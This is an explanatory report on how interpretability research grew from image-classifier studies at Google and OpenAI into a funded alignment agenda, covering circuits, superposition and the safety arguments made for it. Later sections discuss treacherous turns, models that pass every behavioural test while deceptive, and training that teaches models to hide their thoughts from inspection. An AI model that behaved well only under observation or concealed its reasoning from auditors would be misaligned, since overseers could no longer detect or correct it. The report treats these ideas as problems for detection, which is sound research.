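# How interpretability became a central agenda of funded alignment research

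## What is interpretability research, and what would make it a central agenda?

Interpretability research is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does by examining what happens inside it. Neural networks are the programs behind image recognition, chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and most of what people now call artificial intelligence. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Engineers choose the data and a training procedure, which adjusts a very large set of numbers, and the result often works well without anyone having specified how.

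Many funders of interpretability research hope it will make AI safer. They count it as part of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend and to detect when they do not. Explaining how interpretability became central to alignment research requires a working idea of what interpretability research involves and some agreed signs that an agenda is central.

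### A network that recognises cars

Take a network that sorts photographs by what is in them. It consists of neurons, which are small units of arithmetic, stacked in layers. A photograph enters at the bottom as a list of pixel brightnesses. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies some of those numbers by weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. That output is the neuron's activation. In symbols, with inputs x and weights w:

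activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + constant)

The next layer does the same to the activations of the first, and so on up to the top layer, where one neuron per label ("car", "beagle") gives a score. The activations change with every photograph, but the weights stay the same once training ends.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to cars in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The neuron takes input from wheel and window neurons in the layer below, and its weights favour wheels at the bottom of the patch of image it covers and windows at the top. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the wheel neuron has an activation of 3 and the window neuron 2, both weights are 1, and the constant is −4. A car gives 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. A bicycle has wheels but no windows, so its total is 3 − 4 = −1, which is negative, and the neuron outputs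 zero. A house has only windows and also gives zero.

Without labels, someone reading the complete file of weights would learn that neuron 212 adds neuron 87 to neuron 140 and subtracts 4. That description is complete and correct, but it doesn't mention cars. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal 2022 note, Olah compares this to reading a compiled computer program without the programmer's variable names. The line y = x + 5 means little to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. In this comparison, the weights are the program's instructions and the activations are its variables, so a weight becomes meaningful only once someone works out what the activations it connects represent.

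Researchers can't test an image network on every possible picture, because the number of possible pictures grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Olah argues that any approach to interpretability has to get around this problem somehow. People who reverse-engineer software get around it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on all inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description, though a long one. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, which the editors of the online journal Distill thought few enough for a group of people to study one by one. The largest language models already had hundreds of billions of weights when Olah wrote his note, and he warned readers not to expect short explanations.

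### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "car" in InceptionV1. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents only that feature. More generally, researchers treat a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, such as equal parts of neuron A and neuron B.

Researchers define "feature" in different ways, even though the term is important to the field. The glossary of *Zoom In* counts any function of the input that yields a single number. Olah later found this too loose because it includes a "car and cat detector", which seems to be an arbitrary mixture of two things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as units that can't be broken down into simpler independent ones, and they want to include features that humans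 have no word for. Barez and colleagues tie the term to concepts that humans can interpret, and also require that changing the feature changes the network's behaviour.

A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out an identifiable computation. Wheel and window features feeding into a "car" feature form a small circuit. Olah and colleagues stress that claims about circuits can be refuted, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In the made-up car example, setting the weight on wheels to zero should stop the car neuron from activating on any car.

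Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues generated images that excite this neuron and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle likeness uniting them. Such neurons make weights much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

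The car neuron is a clue to where they come from. Olah and colleagues expected to find another clean car detector in the layer above it, but found the car feature spread over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. They called this superposition, a word that now refers to the general hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. A toy case with invented numbers shows that this is possible. Two neurons, A and B, have to carry three features, and neurons in the next layer read the features off by simple sums, with negative totals again becoming zero.

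| Photograph | A | B | "Car" (A + B − 1) | "Poodle" (A − B) | "Beagle" (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poodle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A beagle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A car | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| A poodle and a beagle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works as long as one feature is present at a time, but a photograph of both dogs comes out as a car. More generally, Bereska and Gavves write that overlapping features interfere with one another, but that this can be acceptable when each feature is rare and the activation function removes small errors. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, which leaves room for many overlapping features.

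Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and cite 2024 work showing that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Bereska and Gavves mention another possible cause of these neurons, redundancy due to noise during training. Much of the later funded research nonetheless took superposition as its starting point, including work on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

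### Which inputs mattered, and how the network used them

Input attribution methods, a much larger family, have the more modest aim of scoring the parts of an input by how much they influenced the output. A saliency map of a car photograph, for example, estimates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the "car" score, and highlights the pixels with the most effect. One would expect it to highlight the wheels and windows.

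A saliency map does not show how the network combines the inputs it highlights. The car neuron described earlier has weights of 1 and a constant of −4. A second neuron with the same weights and a constant of −1 would fire at bicycles and houses as well as cars. But on a photograph of a car, a small change in the wheels or windows changes both neurons' outputs by the same amount, so a saliency map cannot distinguish them. Attribution methods may also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues report that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters. They still consider attribution useful for debugging and for a first look.

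Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computation into steps a person can follow. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for the label. Researchers have to work with the network's internal parts and intervene on them to establish cause and effect, for instance by silencing a neuron that responds to wheels and checking whether the "car" score falls. The second condition excludes some well-known techniques in their plain form, such as probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read some property off a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

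In practice, the boundary between mechanistic interpretability and other interpretability research is unclear. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, note that probing long predates mechanistic interpretability, though many people now classify it as part of that field. They also report that researchers in natural language processing accused the newcomers of rediscovering established methods. These unclear labels complicate any count of interpretability research.

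### Older than AI safety

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that for decades the conventional wisdom held neural networks to be inscrutable "black boxes", and that Chris Olah was one of the first to attempt a systematic programme to open them. Amodei worked alongside Olah and acknowledges that this colours his account. The claim about Olah depends on the word "systematic", because researchers were already studying what networks represent internally in the 1980s.

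Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a small network on two family trees. Given a person and a relationship, say Christopher and "wife", it had to produce the right relative, Penelope. Each person entered the network as a single active unit, so nothing in the input marked any two people as alike. The network had to form its own internal patterns, which explicitly represented features of the people that the training facts only implied. Barez and colleagues next describe the work of Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to the internal states of a network as it read sentences word by word. They then turn to Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who in 2014 visualised what the layers of the image classifier AlexNet had learned. Early layers detected edges, and deeper ones responded to increasingly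 complex patterns.

Hinton wanted to show that a network could find good representations by itself, and he was not addressing AI risk. The name "mechanistic interpretability" became common only after the Circuits work of Olah and his colleagues. Researchers were curious about the insides of networks for decades before there was much money for AI safety, so scientific curiosity alone cannot explain why that money went to interpretability.

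### Who pays, and how to tell what is central

Four kinds of funder support alignment research. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ researchers directly. Philanthropies, including the large funder Open Philanthropy (later renamed Coefficient Giving), make grants to universities, non-profit groups and trainees. Governments fund work through research agencies and bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. More recently, venture investors have bought shares in start-ups that hope to sell interpretability tools. Because investors need a return and foundations do not, funders can support the same research for quite different reasons.

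In this report, a research agenda is central if it meets four tests: funders and laboratories commit named teams, money and public goals to it, and it takes up a large share of the field's people and papers.

The easiest test to apply is whether an organisation has a dedicated team, with a leader and staff whose job is interpretability, rather than researchers who turn to it between other projects. Earmarked money is harder to see. A foundation that publishes its grants or opens a call for proposals on the subject leaves a record, but companies seldom publish what a research team costs. A public goal is a statement of what the organisation means to achieve, preferably with a date so that outsiders can check it later. Of the four, goals take the least effort to produce, and an organisation that announces one without assigning staff or money has not committed much.

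The remaining test, a large share of people and papers, applies to the field as a whole. It requires a count, and such counts are easy to get wrong. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. The phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 1,963 for 2024. At face value, these counts show that mechanistic interpretability was growing fast but was still tiny, with a little over one per cent as many publications as explainable artificial intelligence in 2024.

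Both parts of that claim are uncertain. The authors warn that the database does not index the blogs and forums where much of the work appeared, and that many relevant papers never use the term. Other databases can overcount instead. In PubMed, most of the papers they found were about mechanistic explanations in medicine. Some of the growth may also come from researchers renaming work they were already doing. The relevant measure here is interpretability's share of alignment research, not of explainable AI, but alignment is a far smaller field and no standard database has a category for it.

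### Reasons, causes and justifications

Suppose a foundation funds an interpretability group and writes that it did so because the work could expose deceptive AI systems. That statement shows what reason the foundation gave, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the grant. Perhaps the foundation had money to spend that year, its staff knew the group's leader well, and no other team with a credible plan had applied. In that case, the foundation might have made the same grant for a different reason, or made no grant if the leader had taken another job, even with the same reason. Finding the cause means asking what would have happened under different circumstances, and the useful evidence is about timing, who was available, and what similar funders did. The foundation's staff could sincerely believe the reason they gave even if the decision depended on these circumstances.

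Funders and researchers can also have different motives. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says he is interested in how these systems accomplish tasks that nobody knows how to program. He says people would scramble to understand an alien organism that landed on Earth with the same abilities. A researcher could spend a career on this scientific question without any view on AI risk, while a funder may pay for the same experiments because of their view on that risk.

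Whether the decision was justified is a separate question with two parts. The first is whether it was sensible given what people knew at the time, including what else the money could have funded. The second is whether the research succeeded. Either can be true without the other. On the second, Barez and colleagues observe that many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and they judge that assumption largely untested as of 2026.

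## What did the early work at Google and OpenAI show?

Mechanistic interpretability grew out of studies of image classifiers by Chris Olah and his colleagues between 2015 and early 2021, first at Google and then at OpenAI. They started by making pictures of what a network responds to, and ended by rebuilding a small piece of one by hand. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for interpretability research in late 2021, it cited these studies as evidence that people could reverse-engineer a neural network at all.

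### Drawing what a neuron responds to

Researchers use feature visualization to find out what a neuron responds to. They construct an image from scratch, so everything in it is there because it raised the neuron's activation. They can also search a collection of photographs for the ones that activate the neuron most, but if every photograph of a dumbbell also includes an arm, the results don't show whether the neuron responds to the dumbbell or to the arm.

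The procedure starts with an image of random noise. A program calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. This is gradient ascent. Training adjusts a network's weights in a similar way, but here the weights stay fixed.

On its own, this mostly produces static. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the results as full of meaningless fine patterns that the network nonetheless responds to strongly. One remedy is to penalise unnatural images. The procedure then looks for the image x that maximises

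a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) measures how unnatural the image looks, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. At each step the program replaces x with

x + η∇[a(x) − λR(x)]

where ∇ stands for the list of effects of changing each pixel, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A simple choice for R adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels.

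Suppose an invented neuron responds to only two neighbouring pixels, with brightnesses p and q, and has an activation of 2p + q. Brightening p raises the activation twice as much as brightening q, so without a penalty the gap between p and q grows at every step. Over a whole image, gaps like this look like static. With a penalty of (p − q)² and λ = 1, the gap stops growing once it reaches 0.25, because widening it further would add more to the penalty than to the activation.

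In 2009, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced the core idea, which was to adjust an input image until it strongly activated a chosen unit in a network. They used hardly any penalty to keep the images natural. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), by two Google engineers and Olah, then an intern there, made the idea famous. They generated an image of a banana from noise, requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated. When they tried the same with "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with muscular arms. They guessed that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm. Ordinary testing could easily miss this flaw, since a network that relies on arms will do well on any test where the dumbbells come with arms.

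In the better-known half of that work, researchers started with a photograph and repeatedly amplified whatever a whole layer of the network detected in it. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each round made it more bird-like, until a detailed bird appeared. Google released the code as DeepDream, and artists took it up. The technique gave researchers only a rough sense of how abstract each layer's features were.

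*Feature Visualization* moved from whole layers to single neurons, with an appendix of pictures covering all of InceptionV1. To reduce static in most of its images, it used small movements instead of the penalty above. At each of 2,560 steps, the program shifted the image by a few pixels, rotated it by up to five degrees and rescaled it slightly before calculating how to change it, which favours patterns that survive such movements. *Feature Visualization* also adjusted how the program measured distance between images, so that fine patterns developed more slowly.

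The article shows how a single picture can mislead researchers about what a neuron responds to. The first picture generated for one neuron seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. The researchers then generated several pictures that had to differ from one another, and some of those had no eyes. The neuron turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur, and one of the photographs that activated it was of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

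### From single neurons to maps

Feature visualization shows what a neuron responds to, but not what the network did with a particular photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) therefore combined it with attribution and with standard techniques for condensing many numbers into a few. In Google's announcement example, a viewer could see that the network had detected a floppy ear and how much this raised the probability of "labrador retriever". Google also released its visualization code as a free library, Lucid, with notebooks that let anyone reproduce the pictures in a web browser.

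*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (March 2019) visualized combinations of neurons. To make an activation atlas, researchers record a layer's activations for a large number of images and arrange them on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. They divide the map into a grid, average the activations within each cell, and draw a feature visualization of each average. The paper's map of InceptionV1 has regions for electronics, buildings, food, animal ears and watery backgrounds, and each cell carries the label of the class it most supports. An atlas gives a useful overview of what a layer represents, but an average over many images doesn't explain how the network computes anything.

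### The Clarity team and its three claims

The atlases were a joint project of Google and OpenAI because Olah had changed employers. He was at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, when he and Satyanarayan announced *Building Blocks* in March 2018. A year later, he and Schubert were at OpenAI, and in *Introducing Activation Atlases* they described the collaboration as "safety-relevant research". Shan Carter, who had announced the atlases for Google, had joined them at OpenAI by March 2020. OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team, thus formed gradually over those two years.

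Its best-known publication is *Zoom In*, which six OpenAI researchers published that month. In 2018, Olah had started trying to explain neurons through their weights, and Gabriel Goh extended the work. Nick Cammarata then applied it to much larger circuits, while Ludwig Schubert studied one family of neurons in detail, and Michael Petrov and Carter built tools. *Zoom In* was the first in a series of articles known as the Circuits thread. *Thread: Circuits* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020) lists nine authors for the series. Olah led the team until December 2020, when he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic.

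*Zoom In* makes three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the basic units of a network. They correspond to directions in activation space, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. The authors call this universality.

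Olah and colleagues presented these claims as speculative. They compared them to three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of those have held up, but the third was badly wrong.

As evidence for the first claim, the team mainly cited thousands of hours spent studying neurons. They acknowledged that other researchers doubted the claim, and that some thought image networks respond mostly to texture. Some of the features the team found were ones nobody had looked for, which counts in the claim's favour. One family of neurons responds to fine detail on one side of an image patch and a smooth area on the other. This puzzled the team until they realised that it helps to find the edges of objects when the background is out of focus.

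The car neuron described earlier illustrates the second claim, and its output depends on where the wheels and windows are as well as whether they are present. A neuron in InceptionV1 is connected to each neuron in the layer below by a small grid of weights, one for every position in the patch of image it covers. In the earlier made-up example, the wheel activation was 3, the window activation was 2 and the constant was −4. If the wheel weight is 1 in the bottom row of the grid and 0 elsewhere, and the window weight is 1 in the top row and 0 elsewhere, an upright car still gives 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. An overturned car has its wheels at the top and its windows at the bottom, where their weights are 0, so the total is −4 and the neuron outputs 0.

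Someone who knows what cars look like could have guessed this arrangement without seeing the weights. In *Interpretability*, published by Bergal and Beckstead (2021), Olah proposes that one standard for understanding a network is a theory that accounts for every weight and ideally predicts the weights before anyone looks at them. He admits that this is tricky, because researchers need to look at weights to come up with a theory.

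The third claim, universality, had the least evidence. The team had found two kinds of simple feature, including curve detectors, in four different image networks, and called this evidence anecdotal. They thought circuits research could continue if universality were false, but would be much less valuable, because researchers would have to start afresh on each new network and could hope to keep up with only a few important ones.

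### Checking a curve detector

The team tested its method most thoroughly on a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Curves were a sensible choice because they lay between edges, which most researchers already accepted that networks detect, and things like ears, which many doubted that networks detect.

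*Zoom In* summarises seven checks, four of which only involve showing the neurons images. Feature visualization produced curves. The photographs that activated each neuron most contained curves at the expected angle. Artificial drawings of curves also activated the neurons, but straight lines and sharp corners did not activate them strongly. When the researchers slowly rotated a photograph, one neuron stopped responding as the next in the family began to respond.

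The other three checks involve the weights. The layer below contains simpler curve detectors, and the weights that connect one of these to a full curve detector of similar orientation form a curve. In effect, the full detector adds up evidence that a short stretch of curve runs in the right direction at each point along the curve. Simple detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points, so they lower the total. The researchers also looked at the next layer, where the neurons that take input from curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes.

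Finally, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, without training, following the scheme they had worked out. The handwritten detectors behaved much like the originals. Because the handwritten weights had to work, this is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of the weights, which can be wrong without anyone noticing. However, a programmer could write some sort of curve detector without ever having seen InceptionV1, so the result counts mainly because the scheme came from the real weights. The original also has many smaller weights that the team could not explain. Olah and colleagues accept that the neurons might occasionally respond to something other than curves, though they think such cases must be rare or weak.

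### How much of a network this covered

According to Olah, the largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered by 2021 was the curve circuit, with about 50,000 parameters (weights and constants). The largest language models had at least two million times as many. He estimated that about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons had been reverse-engineered, and called the network by far the closest to being fully understood.

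Both figures are Olah's own estimates, and he led the programme. The 30% comes to roughly 3,000 of the about 10,000 neurons, but few of these can have been studied nearly as closely as the curve detectors. Olah wrote that nobody fully understood any non-trivial neural network.

He had some reasons to expect faster progress. Many neurons come in families that differ only in orientation, so explaining one explains much of the rest. He wrote that this could simplify the task by as much as 50 times in the early layers of image networks. Nobody knew whether language models had similar regularities.

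### Neurons that respond to words and pictures

The team's last major result from this period came from CLIP, a different kind of image network that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. In his interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Olah said that CLIP's early layers resembled those of other image networks, which he took as further support for universality. Near the output, though, the team found neurons much more abstract than any in InceptionV1.

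One neuron responds to the colour yellow, to an image of the written word "yellow", and to the words "lemon" and "banana". Another responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and his written name. The researchers called these multimodal neurons, and Olah compared them to neurons that neuroscientists had found in the human brain, which respond to both a particular celebrity's face and her name.

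CLIP also had neurons related to race, religion, mental illness, pregnancy and other personal attributes. A neuron that responded to Asian culture made the network more likely to choose "I feel pressured" for an image. Bias research had tended to focus on a few categories, such as race and gender, so a standard test might have left out some of these attributes. The article on these neurons came out in March 2021, after Olah had left OpenAI.

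### A journal of their own

Most of this research appeared in Distill, a journal that allowed interactive diagrams. Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research founded it in March 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)*. Distill (2018) reported over a million readers in little more than a year, a large audience for a technical journal. The Circuits thread invited readers to join the project through a public chat group, and *Zoom In* thanks several outsiders for detailed feedback they gave there.

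Olah and Carter were two of the three chief editors of Distill, the journal that published their main results. Distill tried to address this conflict of interest by bringing in outsiders. Ian Goodfellow handled the review of *Feature Visualization*, and Phillip Isola was acting editor for the activation atlases. Some critics still saw the journal as a way to promote its editors. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and the released code let others check many of them, but readers in 2020 had less independent review to rely on than they would expect from a journal.

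In July 2021, the editors announced a one-year hiatus and warned that it might become indefinite. They were burnt out, having often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early submission. Distill (2021) explains that they had also stopped believing in the journal's purpose, which was to win academic recognition for unusual formats. They had concluded that the journal made little difference, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and conservative ones were not persuaded by the journal. This counts against the idea that interpretability gained its standing by having a journal. Distill's readership and the quality of its explanations may well have mattered more, though nobody has measured either effect.

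### What stood in the way by early 2021

The work was slow and mostly manual. A researcher had to look at pictures, guess what a neuron responded to, and test the guess, then repeat this for neighbouring neurons before the weights between them made sense. Researchers also had no agreed way to judge the results. Olah and colleagues noted that some researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods and others wanted user studies, but they themselves preferred to make falsifiable claims about small parts of a network.

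Nearly all of the early work at Google and OpenAI concerned image networks. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes 2014 to 2020 as an era of vision models, and says that he and Olah decided to apply interpretability to language only when they left to start Anthropic. By then OpenAI had built GPT-3, a far larger network that produced text. Even among image networks, InceptionV1 was a favourable case because its neurons match recognisable concepts unusually often, and the researchers who studied it did not know why they do.

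Polysemantic neurons were the hardest problem because more labour would not solve them. Olah gives the example of someone checking a network for bias. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, that is fairly clear evidence of bias. If a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, the connection might only reflect the fact that cars have wheels. *Zoom In* suggests that researchers could either "unfold" a network into a larger one where each neuron has a single meaning, or train networks that never develop polysemantic neurons. As of early 2021, the team had not shown that either approach would work.

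## How did looking inside networks come to be argued for as a safety method?

The studies of image classifiers showed that people could understand small parts of a network, but did not show how this would make a dangerous AI system safer. Olah had thought about that question and had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems in the field, but he had published little of his argument for interpretability as a safety method. In late 2019, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who had discussed the argument with him at length, wrote it up.

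### Four ways it might help

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) lists four ways Olah thought interpretability could help, in his order of importance. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Hubinger stressed that the post was his own interpretation, and Olah replied that it was a pretty accurate account of his views.

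The first argument was that interpretability would let developers audit a system before releasing it. They would examine what it had learned and, if they found something dangerous, discard it and try again. The Clarity team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The team wanted methods that would find such flaws reliably. In the game, though, a person hides the flaw and the network does nothing to protect it. Hubinger therefore limits the claim to systems that aren't actively trying to deceive the tools.

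Olah also hoped that machine-learning researchers, who mostly improve their systems by trial and error, would instead design them deliberately, based on an understanding of why a design succeeds. That understanding should also help them foresee how a design fails. He also expected attitudes to change. People who have only seen bridges made of piled-up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they have seen an engineer analyse a structure, they will notice when nobody has done so.

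Olah also hoped that people could give a network feedback on its reasoning as well as its answers during training, much as teachers ask students to show their work. *Building Blocks* had already warned that training a network to look good through a particular tool may teach it to fool that tool.

The most unusual idea was "microscope AI". Developers would train a network to predict data, never let it act in the world, and learn from it by studying its insides. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give linguists access to what the network had learned about language instead of producing translations. Olah accepted that systems that act would probably be more useful to their owners and outcompete microscope AI, so he put most of his hope in the other routes.

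All of this required interpretability to work very well, and Hubinger reports that Olah's belief in that possibility set him apart from many safety researchers. Olah imagined translating a network into code that people could read, even if the code was as long as the core of the Linux operating system. Olah also theorized that very simple models are easy to understand, somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to form clean concepts, and stronger ones become clearer again. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected models to keep getting clearer until they reached roughly human-level performance, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become alien to people. A comparison between image classifiers is weak evidence for a prediction about human-level AI.

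In a comment on Hubinger's post, Olah said that if these views seemed new to alignment researchers, the credit should go to a separate community loosely clustered around Distill. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had strongly influenced the microscope idea, and Nick Cammarata had coined the name. Not everyone in that community shared Olah's views on safety, so part of the safety case came from people who were brought together by an interest in explaining and visualising networks. Olah also admitted that he was probably motivated more by aesthetics than by optimism, having spent almost seven years obsessed with what goes on inside neural networks. He evidently did not need the safety case to do the research, though the case could still be sound.

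### Doubts from other safety researchers

Some readers doubted that Olah's translation into code was possible. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, asked how code made of discrete steps could be faithful to a network that works with continuous quantities. Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team answered that the aim was a readable version that could replace the original without losing accuracy, and that people can understand numerical algorithms well. Dai also thought that giving feedback on a network's reasoning would be a very inefficient way to program, like starting from random code and changing it a little at a time.

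Ben Pace made a different objection, which would apply even if the translation succeeded. Programmers find it very hard to secure a codebase that someone else wrote without security in mind, even though they can read every line of it.

Olah said that critics usually accepted his progress on image networks but expected the approach to fail on systems that were much larger, used language or made plans. He thought this was reasonable, but replied that in 2013 nobody had expected so much progress on image networks either. About a year later, Daniel Filan reviewed the post and still considered feasibility the strongest objection, because he did not expect inspecting neurons and weights by hand to scale. He also considered how the microscope idea applied to the board game Go. Players had learned a great deal from watching stronger programs, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new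 about Go by looking inside one.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, supported interpretability for a more ordinary reason. He thought that people build useful things by understanding how the parts work, and that AI should be no exception. But he said this view would be a poor guide if AI progress involved a sudden jump to much more capable systems. If progress is gradual, engineers will meet mild versions of a problem in weak systems, and can use interpretability tools to diagnose and fix them while mistakes are still tolerable. After a sudden jump, the first system with a serious problem might already be too powerful to correct, and engineers would have tried their tools only on much weaker ones.

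Shah expected gradual progress. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) reports that he gave a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention, largely because he expected researchers to correct problems as they arose. Like Olah, he thought more powerful systems would become more interpretable. Someone who shared his optimism would have a reason to use interpretability, but less reason to treat it as urgent. Olah's case also depends on the pace of progress. If networks become alien soon after reaching human level, the tools will stop helping at about that point, but this matters much less if developers reach it slowly.

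### The argument from unknown problems

Olah made a tighter argument in 2021, in a text he wrote for an Open Philanthropy grant programme. Bergal and Beckstead published it that October. It has four premises:

1. Testing catches known safety problems, meaning those that developers can anticipate or easily observe, and human feedback can then hopefully fix them.
2. Testing misses unknown problems. Nobody thinks to test for some of them, and a model may also behave well in training and badly elsewhere.
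3. Software engineers deal with unanticipated problems largely by reading and reasoning about code.
4. People can reverse-engineer a network's weights into algorithms that they can read in the same way.

Olah concludes that auditors could catch unknown problems in a network by reading it.

Reading a program's code can reveal a fault that testing misses. For example, a payroll program might pay everyone correctly except on 29 February. Every test its developers run in March would pass, but a reviewer who reads the code could see the line containing that date.

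In the extreme case of the second premise, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn, a model understands that it is in training and behaves well only until training is over. Bostrom's point was that a friendly system and an unfriendly one both have reason to behave well under observation, so good behaviour does not distinguish them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that developers think there is a 10% chance that their model is deceptive. An honest model always passes their checks, and a deceptive one passes with probability m. After the model passes,

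chance that it is deceptive = 0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9)

If a deceptive model can pass every behavioural test, m is 1 and the chance stays at 10%, however many tests the developers run. If inspecting the model's insides also exposes 60% of deceptive models, m falls to 0.4 and the chance drops to about 4%. Even an unreliable inspection is useful, as long as it is harder to fool than the behavioural tests.

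The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Testing clearly has gaps, and reading code clearly helps programmers, even if Pace's point about security shows that it is no guarantee. But nobody had read more than a small part of a network. Olah's evidence was the Circuits work and CLIP's neurons for personal attributes. The CLIP result shows that inspection can find something nobody was looking for, but a neuron that responds to religious images is probably much easier to recognise than a plan to deceive someone.

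The premise also requires the reading to be nearly complete, because a problem could lie in any part that nobody has understood. One of Olah's proposed standards works like a proof by induction. Researchers start with a theory of what every neuron does. Then, layer by layer, they assume their theories about the previous layer are correct and show that the weights produce the behavior they claim for the next. He suggested that the same procedure could verify certain claims about safety, but acknowledged that it depended heavily on the assumption that humans can understand every feature.

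Olah had two ideas for reducing how much of a model researchers would have to read. In a fictional success story, researchers discover that only 0.1% of a model handles social reasoning, so any attempt to mislead people would have to show up there. He also suggested comparing each new model with its predecessor and checking only the differences. Both ideas depend on networks being conveniently organised, and nobody had shown that language models were.

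Auditors would also have to decide what counts as a model deceiving its users, and Olah gave two possible definitions. In the weaker one, the model internally represents a statement as false and produces it anyway. In the stronger one, it also represents another participant in the conversation and aims to persuade them of the falsehood. A model writing dialogue for a lying character in a novel would seem to meet the weaker definition without deceiving anyone.

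### Why Paul Christiano became more optimistic

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, responded a week later in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (Christiano, 2021). He called his thoughts off-the-cuff and said he was no expert on the subject. He was very afraid of a powerful AI doing something deliberately destructive that nobody wanted, and wrote that the simplest argument for interpretability was that it would give people a much clearer warning. Many proposals for training safe AI also relied on interpretability in some way. He shared the worry that training a model not to appear to have certain thoughts would teach it to hide them, but believed the warning would be valuable regardless.

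Christiano was much more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier, and gave Olah much of the credit for championing it since then. He was most excited by a preliminary experiment in the Circuits work that used handwritten curve detectors. Researchers silenced the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, which lowered its accuracy by 3.3%, and then recovered half of that loss by substituting the handwritten versions. He thought replacing part of a network without making it worse was the right goal, and that success would be stronger evidence than researchers had for anything else they thought they knew about neural networks.

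He cautioned that the sample was so small that the result might be noise. He added that silencing neurons could be unusually damaging, in which case even a crude imitation might recover half the loss, and that curve detectors could be among the easiest parts of a network to understand. The experiment supports his enthusiasm for the method more than it supports any claim about how much progress researchers had made.

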